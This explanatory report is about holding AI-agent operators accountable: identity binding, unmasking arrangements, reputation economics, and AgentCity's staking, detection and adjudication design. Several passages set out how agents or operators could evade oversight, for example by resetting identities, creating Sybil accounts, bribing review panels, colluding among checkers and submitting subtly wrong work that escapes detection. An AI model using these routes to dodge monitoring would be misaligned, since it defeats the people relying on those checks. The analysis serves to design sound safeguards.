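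In June, China's internet regulator published draft rules for digital identities that work across platforms, 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《促进分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见的通知* (2026). The draft made registration voluntary and set out how people, public bodies, companies and industrial equipment could obtain a verified identity, with no separate category for AI agents. It also let users issue their own credentials authorising someone to handle business for them, and an operator could conceivably give such a credential to an agent. The regulator issued the rules in late November through 国家网信办's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026).

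These projects show that China is taking several approaches to building agent identity. The number of identity codes does not show whether anyone has used one to trace a harmful act to a responsible person.

### When one agent starts another

In the Chinese system, a sub-agent (an agent that another agent creates or hires) doesn't need its own registration if it uses its parent's connector. It inherits the parent's link to the operator and signs with the parent's key. This spares the operator a manual step every time an agent splits up a task, but it makes it harder to tell from the record which agent did what.

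A digital signature shows that whoever made it had the private key. Suppose a parent agent and four sub-agents share one key, and one of them places a fraudulent order. Any of the five could have produced the signature on that order, so it doesn't show which one did. He and colleagues list as a limitation that an action can be attributed only to the group of agents sharing the key.

When five agents share a key, a victim who wants compensation may not need to know which one caused the harm, because all five lead to the same operator. The operator does need to know in order to fix the problem, and would need detailed internal logs to find the faulty agent. A service that wants to block that agent has to reject the shared key, which also blocks the other four. The operator also loses some privacy, since services can see that calls from all five belong together.

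Lin and colleagues' method has a similar limit. Two copies of a program have the same fingerprint, so a proof that the registered program ran does not by itself show which copy acted.

Giving each sub-agent its own key would solve this, but if a research agent starts 200 sub-agents that run for a minute each, its operator will not register them by hand. The parent could instead sign a short-lived credential for each one, limited to its part of the job. A service could then follow the signatures from the sub-agent to the parent to the operator, if somebody keeps the records after the sub-agents have gone. But an attacker who takes over the parent could also use it to sign credentials for their own agents.

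A hired sub-agent that has a different operator needs its own binding to that operator. If an AI travel agent passes a hotel booking to another company's agent, the chain leads to two parties. A complete record of the signatures will show what each agent did, but not which party should pay.

### Who can unmask the operator?

How widely an operator's name must be known depends on the penalty. Bans and slashing can work without a name, as long as the operator cannot easily return under a new identity. A court usually needs the name, but only after something has gone wrong. Only the loss of standing among colleagues, customers and neighbours requires the public to know who runs the agent. The four arrangements in the table differ in who can reveal the name.

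| Arrangement | Who can unmask the operator | Who could abuse the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Anyone | Harassers, competitors, data brokers |
| State escrow | A legal authority that can compel the agencies holding the records | A government that faces weak courts |
| User-controlled disclosure | Anyone the operator chooses to tell | An operator who refuses after causing harm |
| Threshold cryptography | A set number of keyholders acting together | Keyholders who collude, or who block a proper trace |

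Public naming would have given Shambaugh a person to hold responsible, but it would also have exposed that person to the witch hunt Shambaugh wanted to avoid. It exposes every well-behaved operator to the same risk.

The European Union's digital identity wallet is the main example of user-controlled disclosure. People hold their own credentials and choose which details to show, for instance that they are over 18. He et al. object that an operator can choose to show nothing, and that the wallet has no built-in way for a court to get the details when the user refuses. An agent that makes thousands of decisions also cannot keep asking its operator what to disclose. A service can refuse to deal with anyone who withholds their details, but this protects only the service's own customers, not bystanders such as Shambaugh, who have no chance to set such a condition.

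He and colleagues also find a technical weakness in the wallet. European law forbids the issuer of a credential from tracking how people use it without their authorisation, but the current design attaches the same issuer signature to a credential each time someone presents it. An issuer that obtains a record of the transaction from a website could recognise its signature and link the transaction to the user.

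Threshold cryptography splits the power to reveal a name among n keyholders, so no single institution has to be trusted with it. Any k keyholders can reveal a name together, and the mathematics prevents fewer than k from doing so. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, two corrupt keyholders cannot unmask anybody, and a legitimate trace can still go ahead if two are unavailable. Raising the threshold to five would make abuse harder but would let any one keyholder block every trace.

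China's two-agency system also requires two parties to contribute, but it keeps their records apart through administrative rules rather than mathematics, as a threshold scheme would. He et al. concede that threshold cryptography resists abuse better, but say that adopting it would have meant rebuilding the national identity service and that the keyholders would in practice still be state appointees. The second point weakens the case for threshold cryptography only if the government appoints every keyholder. A scheme that gave keys to courts, a privacy regulator and independent organisations would be harder for one ministry to control.

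He and colleagues choose among these arrangements by asking whether operators have more to fear from companies or from the state. If companies are the bigger threat, escrow protects operators by keeping their names out of commercial hands. If the state is, users should control disclosure themselves. He and colleagues add that nobody should deploy escrow where the courts cannot credibly restrain the tracing authority. They acknowledge that the Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies, but they leave open whether the courts provide enough restraint, and the case for the Chinese system depends on whether they do.

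The test also creates a problem when an agent whose operator registered in one country defrauds someone in another. He et al. argue that a country with strong legal protections should refuse a foreign tracing request unless the request meets the same standards. They predict that the market for agents will split according to these standards. The operator may therefore remain anonymous to the victim even though one government can identify them.

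### Does linking an agent to a person expose the person?

Flanagan, who works on digital identity, worries that efforts to identify agents will also identify the people who use them. Someone might use an agent because of a disability, while managing an illness, or to look for new work without telling current clients. An agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history does, because they may include what the person wants and on what conditions. Flanagan gives the example of a flight that has to suit a medical condition, stay under a certain price and get the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out.

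He and colleagues reply that linking an agent to a person need not mean disclosing who the person is. A service can confirm that a verified person is behind an agent, which is enough to accept an order, while the person's name stays hidden unless a legal authority asks for it. Flanagan similarly says that a service can establish that an agent has the authority to do something without knowing who granted it.

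The Chinese system builds on a national service that already works this way. 羊城晚报's *什么是网号、网证？* (2026), a newspaper explainer, reports that platforms may not demand plain identity details from people who verify through that service, unless the law provides otherwise or the user agrees. The consent exception could weaken the protection considerably if platforms press users to agree.

The reply addresses the concern about naming better than the concern about profiling. In the Chinese system an agent uses the same public address everywhere, so services that pool their records can follow it from one site to the next. An agent that books one household's appointments or trades one firm's stock will soon reveal its operator, whatever the identity system conceals. The State Information Center can also see that several agents share a pairwise reference and build a profile of everything their operator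 runs. One further legal demand would connect that profile to a name. A separate reference for each agent would prevent this profiling, but it would make it harder to cut off all of a person's agents at once.

He and colleagues set out the harshest reading of their own design, in which the state can see the whole agent economy and operators have privacy only from businesses. They answer that binding is voluntary, that businesses cannot see names and that neither agency can unmask anyone alone. These safeguards protect operators against a data broker or a single corrupt official, but they offer little protection against a government that wants to identify its critics, and a new law could make binding mandatory.

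An agent could reduce the exposure by using a different identifier with each service, as personhood credentials do, and showing only the permission that the task requires. Each service could still ban it and keep evidence for a court. But the operator would give up a reputation that follows the agent from one service to another, because a portable record needs something that connects the services.

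### What the standards bodies are working on

Much of the late-2026 standards work concerns this choice of what to reveal and to whom. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up agent identity at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. Flanagan describes discussions in the working groups on OAuth and on WIMSE, which deals with how software identifies itself across systems. Another session, AUDIT, considered how to trace delegation and interactions between agents.

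The joint OAuth and WIMSE session examined how existing identifiers do not always distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. The difference mattered less when a program did the same thing wherever it ran, but two instances of one agent can have different instructions, permissions and operators. Flanagan considers an agent that creates a sub-agent, asks what the service at the other end needs to know, and cautions against assuming that everyone in a transaction needs all of this information.

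Companies already use part of the technology needed to tie an agent to a person. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so a website can confirm that they come from that product. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, checks similar signatures. A website can use these signatures to identify the software or the company behind it, which helps against impostors, but it cannot tell from them which customer gave the instruction.

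Guidance for companies that run agents is converging on a fuller requirement, often called traceable identity. Each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, and narrow, short-lived credentials that the agent cannot pass on. Investigators should be able to establish which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. The Chinese practice of letting sub-agents use their parent's key is hard to reconcile with this guidance, because several agents then share one credential.

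A company also needs a rule for agents that keep working after the session in which a user authorised them has ended, or after the employee who started them has left. It has to decide whether an agent's credentials expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval. Otherwise the agent will remain tied to a correctly verified person who can no longer switch it off.

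## When is the loss of reputation enough to keep an operator honest?

Losing a reputation hurts an operator only if a fresh identity is worth less than the old one. Economists studied this problem on the early internet. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that most cooperation can survive when anyone can drop a name and take another for free, but only if people treat strangers badly.

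### Why newcomers have to pay

In the model, members of a large population meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats a partner who cooperates, the cheat earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of new ones arrives. Players can look up what a name has done before but can't see who is behind it.

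With permanent names, cooperation is easy to sustain, because players can cheat anyone who cheated in the previous period. With free names, a cheat can gain the extra 1 and return under a new name, and nobody can tell them from a newcomer. If players cooperate with newcomers, the cheat goes unpunished. One drastic remedy is for everyone to stop cooperating permanently after anyone's first offence. That deters cheating in theory, but a single accidental click would then end cooperation for everyone.

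The remedy that survives mistakes is to make newcomers pay dues. In some periods veterans cheat the newcomers they meet, and newcomers cooperate anyway because they need a record. Let q be the share of periods in which veterans do this. Someone who cheats today gains 1, and with probability 1 − α is still playing tomorrow, now as a newcomer. In a dues period this costs them 2 if they meet a veteran, because they earn −1 instead of 1. It costs them 1 if they meet another newcomer, whom they could have cheated as a veteran. Since roughly 1 − α of the players are veterans, cheating does not pay if

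(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each period (α = 0.1), veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of periods, and the population loses α/(2 − α), or about 5%, of what full cooperation would have earned. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better, as long as the population is large, mistakes happen occasionally and α is below 0.3. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* reaches a similar conclusion from an evolutionary model, in which players who reward good reputations can survive against name-changers only if they seldom cooperate with strangers.

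In real markets, newcomers face milder forms of dues. New sellers on eBay accept lower prices, and when strangers trade Magic cards, the one without a reputation sends their card first. The operator of a new AI agent might have to charge less for a while or wait until after delivery to be paid. The loss grows with turnover, reaching about 14% if a quarter of the players leave each period. Operators often start agents for one job and then discard them, so if every agent had its own record, the market would consist largely of newcomers.

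Dues also fall on players who cheat by accident. In the model, a veteran who does this abandons the name and starts again at the bottom, because other players cannot tell whether the cheating was deliberate. Operators are often in this position, because their agents can misbehave without being told to.

A market could charge an entry fee for each name instead. Friedman and Resnick show that this works poorly when some participants are much richer than others. In their example, wealthy players mind losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor players do, and the average player stays for ten periods. The fee would have to exceed 100 to cancel a wealthy cheat's gain of 1, but ten periods of cooperation are worth only 10 to a poor player, so no poor player would join. A fee that stops a large company from discarding agents would likewise keep most hobbyists out.

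Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers", which resemble the personhood credentials that DiResta describes. An intermediary certifies one pseudonym per person in each "arena", such as one auction site, and a cryptographic method called a blind signature keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it certified. Players can then trust newcomers from the first day, because a newcomer cannot be a cheat who has returned under a new pseudonym. The scheme fails if a person can borrow someone else's identity to obtain a second pseudonym.

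### Why fake reviewers are hard to exclude

Having to earn a good record deters cheating only if earning it takes honest work. Cheats who can write their own reviews can skip that work. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) examines whether reputation functions, which score each member of a network based on who trusts whom, can prevent this. A function is Sybil-proof if members cannot raise their scores by creating fake identities, and symmetric if a member's score depends only on their position in the network, not on their label. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as one that gives everybody the same score.

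To see why, suppose an attacker creates one fake account for every member of the network and copies every trust link between them. The real and fake networks are now identical, so a symmetric function must give the fake copy of the most trusted member the top score as well. According to Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one account. Google's PageRank is symmetric, and so is a plain average of star ratings.

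The solution is to compute trust from a particular person's point of view. One such method, max-flow, treats trust links as pipes and scores a stranger by how much trust could flow to them from the person asking. An attacker can create any number of links between fake accounts, but any trust that flows through them must first come through a link from someone real. Loiseau notes that under max-flow, fake accounts cannot raise the attacker's own score but can still improve the attacker's rank. He
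 adds that PathRank, another asymmetric method, prevents both. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls full personalization a necessary condition for a Sybil-proof system.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds personalized ratings for AI agents from payment records. It uses 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026 over x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. To rate an unfamiliar seller for a particular buyer, the method finds other customers of the sellers that buyer already uses, then looks at where else those customers spend money. An attacker can send money between their own wallets for little more than the transaction fees, but to get those wallets counted among those customers, they have to spend money at sellers they don't control.

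In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent. Manipulating the usual similarity method, which recommends whatever similar customers bought, cost 0.9%. The ratings also helped predict which sellers buyers would choose. For 23.6% of buyers, the top-ranked seller was the next new one they chose, compared with 3.7% when Ramji and colleagues ranked sellers by number of customers.

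This method has two drawbacks as a way of disciplining operators. First, a seller has a different reputation with every buyer, and none with a buyer who has no payment history, so there is no single public score to lose. Second, a payment record shows that a customer paid but not whether they were satisfied, so a customer who paid a fraudulent seller looks, for a while, like one who recommends it. The method is therefore better at resisting fake praise than at spreading genuine complaints.

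Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that no reputation system can be generalizable, trustless and Sybil-resistant at once, so some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. Giving up trustlessness means letting someone vouch for identities. The computer scientist John Douceur had earlier reached a similar conclusion, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarizes. He found that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule out Sybil attacks under realistic assumptions.

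### When a good reputation becomes worth stealing with

Even an operator who earned a good reputation honestly may decide to exploit it for profit. Gatta and colleagues model this as an agent's decision, but the same calculation applies to whoever receives the money, so the operator is the decision-maker below.

The operator's reputation has a level F (how good the reviews are) and a maturity M (how much evidence supports them), both between 0 and 1. These determine v, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so when F is 0.9, raising M from 0.1 to 0.9 triples v from 0.3 to 0.9.

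In each period the operator chooses between two courses:

- **Honest work.** The operator earns a fee f on each dollar of volume and decides how much to spend on quality. Better work brings better feedback, which moves F upwards. M moves with the amount of recent activity.
- **A one-off theft.** The operator takes a share θ of the money currently in the agent's hands, loses any deposit, and pays a re-entry cost R. The agent then restarts with a worse reputation, under either a new name or the old one.

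Let k be the required deposit as a share of volume, r the cost per period of tying up a dollar, and β the weight that the operator gives to next period's income compared with this period's. Write V for the value of all future income from a given reputation, assuming that the operator makes the best choice every time. The two courses are then worth

Honest work: (f − r·k)·v − cost of quality + β·V(reputation after honest work)

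Theft: (θ − k)·v − R + β·V(reputation after the restart)

Gatta and colleagues call the second amount minus the first the temptation. They prove that V never falls when F or M rises, which is their formal reason for calling reputation a form of capital. But a better reputation also raises v, which appears in the theft line too, so an operator with more business can steal more as well as lose more.

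Which effect is larger depends mainly on the operator's patience. This is clearest when reputations change very slowly, so that an honest operator keeps roughly the same volume and a thief who restarts stays near the lowest reputation. An extra dollar of volume then adds θ to the one-time proceeds of theft and f to the income from each period of honest work, a stream worth f/(1 − β) today. Without a deposit, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if θ is larger than f/(1 − β) and shrinks if θ is smaller.

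The next table shows an example of this with invented numbers. A thief can take 60% of a quarter's volume, the fee is 5%, re-entry costs $10,000, and a restarted agent handles $1,000 a quarter.

| Volume per quarter | Weight on next quarter's income | Value of staying honest | Value of one theft and a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.80 | $5,000 | $2,200 |
| $100,000 | 0.80 | $25,000 | $50,200 |
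| $20,000 | 0.95 | $20,000 | $2,950 |
| $100,000 | 0.95 | $100,000 | $50,950 |

The patient operator has more reason to stay honest as the business grows. The impatient one is honest while small, mainly because the cost of re-entry would use up most of the stolen money, but it starts to prefer theft once volume passes $28,000 a quarter. Customers who pick the impatient operator's agent for its excellent record are choosing it when the risk of theft is highest. Operators switch from one pattern to the other at a patience weight of about 0.92. That weight includes the operator's chances of still being in business, so a project that may close next year behaves like an impatient one.

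The model applies only to operators who earn something from a reputation. MJ Rathbun's operator had no customers and so had no future fees at risk.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically on a grid of 300 levels and 300 maturities, with 70% of volume open to theft and a 6% fee. The simple rule predicted the boundary between honesty and theft almost exactly when each period changed a reputation by about 0.1%. The rule was less accurate at higher update rates, where temptation could rise with reputation in some parts of the grid and fall in others. Larger deposits and greater patience generally shrank the area in which theft was the better choice.

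They also find that theft can be more attractive to a thief who keeps an old name after bad feedback than to one who has to start again under a new name. This happens when the old name's remaining level and maturity are higher than a new name's would be, and it runs against the usual worry about identity resets. The proof holds the value of future business fixed, but the full numerical solution generally gives the same result.

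The effect depends on how much a theft damages the agent's record. Suppose new feedback makes up a tenth of the score. An agent at 0.9 that steals and receives the worst possible feedback drops to 0.81 and keeps its long history, so its business falls by only about 5%. A new name with the lowest score and no history would attract about 1% of the maximum volume. Persistent names therefore deter theft only where a theft counts for much more than one bad review, for example because the marketplace attaches a fraud warning to the name. An operator who can either keep the damaged name or start a new one will choose whichever loses less business, so a marketplace has to make the loss large in both cases.

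### How large a deposit would replace the missing discipline

A deposit can fill the gap when reputation is too weak. Gatta and colleagues derive a simple threshold by comparing the two courses over a single period and leaving the future out. Theft brings in (θ − k)·v − R, and honest work brings in (f − r·k)·v before any spending on quality. Theft pays better if

(θ − f − k·(1 − r))·v > R

Setting the two sides equal and solving for k gives the deposit at which the operator is indifferent:

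k = (θ − f − R/v) / (1 − r)

In words, this is the share of volume a thief can take, minus the fee, minus the re-entry cost per unit of volume, all divided by one minus the opportunity-cost rate. Gatta and colleagues evaluate it at the largest possible volume, where the fixed re-entry cost matters least.

If tying up money costs 2% a quarter, the threshold deposit for the operator with $100,000 of volume in the table is (0.60 − 0.05 − 0.10) / 0.98, or about 46% of volume. With a deposit of $45,900, the operator ends the quarter with about $4,100 whether they cheat or stay honest. If re-entry is free, the threshold rises to 0.55 / 0.98, or about 56%. The higher figure also applies to an operator who plans to leave the market for good, since they will never pay to re-enter.

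These percentages are too high for any operator who would lose valuable future business by stealing. In the slow-moving case above, the patient operator needs no deposit, because honest work is worth almost twice as much as theft. The impatient operator needs about $28,000, well below $46,000. The one-period threshold is exact if a thief can restore their old reputation immediately, since they then lose no future business. A marketplace that does not know how quickly its operators can rebuild their reputations might reasonably start from the higher figure.

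The threshold is too low in another respect, because the model assumes that every theft is detected and costs the thief the deposit. If only half of thefts are detected, and an undetected thief carries on without paying for re-entry, the deposit has to exceed $104,000, which is more than the entire volume it protects. The threshold also leaves out the cost of good work. If the operator spends $1,000 a quarter on computing and supervision that a thief could skip, the deposit has to rise by roughly another $1,000.

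Deposits also make honest work more expensive. At 2% a quarter, a $45,900 deposit costs the honest operator $918, which is 18% of the $5,000 fee. Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the required deposit never leads operators who stay honest to put more effort into quality, and may lead them to put in less, because each additional customer is worth less to them. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft.

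If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to steal. Suppose locking up a dollar costs 7.5 cents a quarter and the operator weights each quarter at 0.95 of the one before. Keeping that dollar on deposit indefinitely costs $1.50 in today's money, while a thief loses only the $1. For operators with a lot of business, theft therefore becomes more attractive as the deposit grows. Gatta and colleagues assume that fees always exceed the cost of the deposit, so in the slow-moving case this never turns an honest operator into a thief. They leave open what happens if that assumption fails, but suggest that excessive deposits could then backfire. Paying interest on deposits would reduce the problem.

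### One record per agent or one per operator?

So far each operator has had one agent and one record. Many operators will run several agents, and a marketplace must decide whether a theft by one agent damages only that agent's score or the operator's whole record.

Suppose the impatient operator now has five agents that each handle $20,000 a quarter, and registering a replacement is free. If each agent has its own record, a theft through one of them yields $12,000 and sacrifices $5,000 of future fees. The theft pays, and the other four agents are unaffected, so the operator can steal through each of them in turn. If all five share a record, the same $12,000 theft puts $25,000 of future fees at risk and no longer pays.

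The shared record is less of a deterrent to an operator who steals through all five agents at once. The theft would bring in $60,000 against the same $25,000 loss, as it would with a single large agent. Pooling reputations stops small thefts, but an impatient operator still has a reason to take everything and disappear. Only something outside the reputation system, such as a deposit or a legal claim, is likely to deter that.

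Friedman and Resnick's model shows why a shared record helps honest operators, because an operator with a good history doesn't have to prove itself again with each new agent. This matters most for agents that run for a few minutes and could never build a record of their own. A shared record also makes fake reviews easier to spot, because a marketplace that knows which agents have the same operator can ignore the ratings they give one another.

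The drawback of a shared score is that one faulty agent harms the rest. Suppose an operator has nine agents that average 4.8 stars and one that averages 2.0, all with the same number of reviews. The pooled average is 4.52, which is somewhat lower than the nine good agents deserve and far higher than the bad one deserves. The operator has a reason to repair or withdraw the faulty agent, which is the point of penalizing operators, but the score misleads customers until that happens. A shared score can also mislead when no agent is faulty, because two thousand good reviews for bookkeeping are little evidence of how well the same operator's new medical agent works.

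If a marketplace bans an operator because of a fault in one agent, customers of all ten of its agents lose their service. If each agent has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given quarter, an operator with a hundred independent agents has a 63% chance of at least one. A rule that counted incidents would therefore soon exclude every large operator, including the careful ones, so the record would have to show faults relative to the amount of work done. Companies could still get around a shared record by putting risky agents into a separate subsidiary.

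Friedman and Resnick saw a related problem in deciding how broad an arena should be. A single identifier could cover eBay's Beanie Baby auctions, all of eBay, or every auction site on the internet. A broader arena gives customers more evidence and lets a bad reputation follow a person to more places. It also links activities that the person may want to keep apart. Their example is someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

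In a shared record, a lasting pseudonym that the operator cannot easily replace would connect the operator's agents as well as a real name. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, argues more generally that accountability depends more on durable standing and credible sanctions than on naming people publicly. ERC-8004 cannot support such a record by itself, because it does not verify who runs an agent.

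A marketplace could also keep separate records for the agent and its operator and show both. Customers choosing a bookkeeper mostly need the agent's own score, while deterrence depends on the operator's. A new agent would have no reviews of its own, but customers would see its operator's history. A faulty agent's 2.0 stars would stay visible instead of being averaged with the scores of the operator's other nine agents.

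## How do deposits make the operator pay?

A deposit can deter even an operator who plans to leave the market, because the marketplace already holds the money when the agent misbehaves. Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity design (April 2026) applies this idea to a whole market of agents, and its appendices specify the details, including the code.

### AgentCity's six stages

Agents in AgentCity bid for tasks that form part of a larger project, and a sponsor deposits the project's budget in advance. Six stages link an agent's conduct to its owner's money:

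1. **Registration.** The agent deposits a registration stake and records a blockchain address as its "human principal". Any sub-agent or tool it creates inherits that address. An agent that wins a task also locks a separate stake for that task.
2. **Detection.** Software watches for unusual behaviour and checks finished work, and human reviewers can read the logs. A statistical test looks for agents that vote suspiciously alike when the market sets its rules.
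3. **Adjudication.** A panel of people weighs the evidence. It can freeze or release an agent, order a sanction or change the market's basic rules.
4. **Sanctions.** The panel, or in some cases the software alone, takes some of the stake, lowers the agent's reputation or stops it from working.
5. **Settlement.** When work passes its checks, the contract returns the task stake and pays an amount that depends on the agent's reputation.
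6. **Recirculation.** Half of every slashed stake goes to a treasury and half to an insurance pool. The treasury pays bonuses to well-rated agents and fees to panel members.

The last stage makes the market's budget depend partly on misconduct. In Ruan and Zhang's example of a mature market, the treasury takes in about $51,000 a month, including $31,000 from slashing, and pays out about $98,700, almost all of it in bonuses. If the stakes deterred everyone, the slashing income would disappear and the monthly shortfall would grow from about $48,000 to $79,000. Ruan and Zhang suggest capping or reducing the bonuses, or raising fees. Any of these would help the budget, but panel members would still be paid from a fund that grows when they punish someone.

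### What does registration verify?

Ruan and Zhang write that sanctions fall on "a human with legal standing", but the registration code in their appendix does not verify that such a person exists. The code accepts an agent if its identifier has the right format, the principal's address is not blank, the agent's own address is neither registered nor banned, and the stake arrives. The holder of the principal's address does not have to sign anything, so an operator could enter a stranger's wallet or a second one of their own. Before each project, a clerk agent that belongs to the market also checks the agent's signature and reputation, but neither shows who owns the agent.

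The missing check matters more for bans than for slashing because the code records bans against the agent's address. A banned operator can return from a new address by paying another registration stake. The panel can freeze all of an owner's agents only if the owner registered them under the same principal.

An operator can also clear a bad record without waiting for a ban. An agent with no current project can deregister, which deletes its score and refunds its registration stake. An operator whose agent has fallen to 200 points out of 1,000 could take the money, register a new address and start again at 500. As written, the deregistration code does not check for bans, so even a banned agent could withdraw its registration stake. Developers could easily add that check. Operators could still reset their agents' identities easily, though, unless registration tied agents more strongly to the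 people who run them, for example through proof of personhood.

### How large does the stake have to be?

AgentCity's condition for deterrence is

detection probability × stake × share slashed > profit from misconduct

Suppose an operator could gain $500 by cheating, and the market detects 80% of misconduct and slashes half the stake when it does. To deter cheating, the stake has to exceed 500 / (0.8 × 0.5) = $1,250. This is the deterrence condition from Becker's model without the steps of finding the operator and collecting the money, because a stake makes both unnecessary. Unlike Gatta and colleagues' threshold, it accounts for undetected misconduct.

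AgentCity's defaults are a detection probability of 0.805 and a slashed share of 33%, so the required stake is about 3.76 times the possible profit. If an attacker could take the whole value of a $100,000 project through one task, that task needs a stake of $376,259, and Ruan and Zhang recommend three times as much to allow for errors in the estimates. Slashing the entire stake instead of a third would reduce the basic requirement to about $124,000. The prototype's stakes are worth between 38 cents and $5, and Ruan and Zhang calculate that the smallest deters only misconduct worth less than 10 cents.

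The chance of detection depends on the type of misconduct and on how the market checks the work. AgentCity checks work in three ways. The cheapest is a mathematical test, which works when a task has one verifiable answer. For work such as classifying documents, several agents do the same task and the software compares their outputs. A person reviews work that requires judgement. The table gives Ruan and Zhang's assumed detection rates.

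| Misconduct | Mathematical test | Comparison between agents | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting a different output | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Right format, wrong meaning | About 0% | 33–67% | 70–90% |
| Wasting computing resources | About 0% | About 0% | 20–40% |
| Deliberate delay | About 0% | 67% | Over 90% |

No stake can deter misconduct that has no chance of being detected, as Ruan and Zhang acknowledge. If human review would catch 20% of cases, the operator in the $500 example would need a $5,000 stake.

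The default detection probability of 0.805 comes from the second row of the table. Ruan and Zhang assume that three agents check the work, that each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation, and that 12% of agents are willing to collude. Two colluders out of three can approve anything. The result also assumes that the checkers make mistakes independently. If all three run the same model and miss the same things, detection drops to 0.48 and the stake for the $100,000 project rises to about $631,000.

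Even with independent checkers, a detection probability of 0.805 looks too high. The calculation counts a manipulation as detected if one honest checker notices it, but the contract accepts an output when two of the three agree on it. If two checkers have to notice, the probability is only about 0.41, and the operator who could gain $500 would need a stake of about $2,440, nearly twice the original figure.

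### What does one bad result cost?

An operator also loses income when an agent's reputation falls. In AgentCity, scores run from 0 to 1 and every agent starts at 0.5. After each task, the score becomes

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × result

where λ sets how much weight the past carries. The score determines a pay multiplier:

multiplier = 1 + 0.5 × (score − 0.5)

The multiplier is 0.75 for the worst possible score and 1.25 for the best. After fees of 3%, a $1,000 task pays about $728 for the worst score, $970 for a newcomer and $1,213 for the best score.

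Suppose that λ is 0.9 and that an agent with a score of 0.95 delivers work so bad that its result is 0. Its score falls to 0.855, and its pay for the next $1,000 task falls from $1,188 to $1,142, a loss of $46. If the agent then returns to its usual standard, its score recovers gradually, and its total loss, including the first $46, is about $461, less than half the pay for a single task. A different λ would not change this total, because giving more weight to the past makes the first drop smaller but the recovery slower.

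Lost business can cost more than the lower multiplier. AgentCity ranks bids 60% on quality and 40% on price. Quality is the agent's score multiplied by how well its abilities fit the task. After the drop to 0.855, an agent with a perfect fit would have to lower its next bid by about 14% of the task's budget, or about $143 on a $1,000 task, to keep its place in the ranking. An agent with few competitors could ignore the drop.

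A different rule in the appendix deducts fixed amounts from a score out of 1,000. An agent loses 50 points for missing a deadline and 100 if the panel takes a task away from it after a valid freeze. A loss of 100 points lowers the multiplier by 0.05, which amounts to $48.50 on the same task. Under both rules, a well-rated agent loses little from an occasional bad result. This is fair to honest operators, but it means that deterring an occasional theft depends on the stake.

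### Who decides that an agent misbehaved?

Software can apply a rule such as a deadline without anybody's judgement. AgentCity also automatically freezes an agent that makes more than 40 tool calls or exchanges more than 120 messages during a task. It does the same if an agent's output differs from that of its own last 20 tasks by more than two standard deviations. These rules detect unusual behaviour, which may not be misconduct. The comparison with past tasks will miss an agent that has cheated since its first task, and it may freeze an honest agent that tries a new kind of work.

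Three freezes within 20 minutes halt the whole project, so an attacker could sabotage a competitor by provoking freezes in its agent. Ruan and Zhang therefore raise the limit for well-rated agents, up to six freezes for an agent with a perfect score. This protects those agents from sabotage, but it also gives their operators more room to cheat.

The panel decides whether a freeze was justified. Ruan and Zhang recommend seven members and require each to deposit a stake worth one seventh of the project's value. They reason that an attacker would have to bribe five of the seven, and that each would want at least as much as the stake they could lose. The bribes would therefore cost at least 5/7 of the project's value, or roughly $71,400 for a $100,000 project.

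An attacker who could take the full $100,000, the worst case that Ruan and Zhang use to size the task stake, would keep $28,600 after paying the bribes. The bribes might also be much cheaper, because a panel member loses their stake only if two thirds of the panel, again five members, vote to take it. The five bribed members would not vote against themselves, and the other two are too few to reach that threshold. The design includes a watchdog over the panel, so the 71% figure depends on whether the watchdog can punish members without the panel's votes.

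Panel members may not judge a case if their address is connected to one of the agents involved. This rule has the same weakness as registration, because someone who owns an agent through a second wallet would pass the check.

A larger group of paid checkers, often called validators, could replace the panel. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network that audits the reasoning of AI systems. Its auditors include conventional programs, language models and human experts. They deposit stakes, and larger stakes carry more weight in the vote. According to the paper's proofs, the verdicts remain correct with 30% adversarial participation, and honest auditors profit while malicious ones lose money.

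TRUST also adjusts slashing for the auditor's reputation. Such a rule can either lower or raise penalties for auditors with good records. Lower penalties keep one honest mistake from ruining a careful auditor, but they make cheating cheapest for the auditors whom others trust most. Higher penalties make both cheating and honest mistakes more expensive for these auditors, which may discourage them from taking difficult cases.

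Deciding who should pay is harder still when a group of agents fails together. Huang and colleagues point out that ordinary audits tend to blame the last agent that handled the work, even if an earlier one made the error. Their method, which traces the error back through the agents' interactions, identified the true source in 70% of cases, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods. If a contract slashed stakes based on these findings alone, the guilty party would go unpenalized in three cases out of ten, and an innocent operator might pay instead.

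### When honest operators lose their stakes

Ruan and Zhang expect their test for unusual output to raise a false alarm about 2.3% of the time if the measurements follow a bell curve, an assumption they have not yet confirmed. A false alarm does not have to cost the operator anything, because the panel can label the freeze a mistake, and the agent then restarts the task with its score intact.

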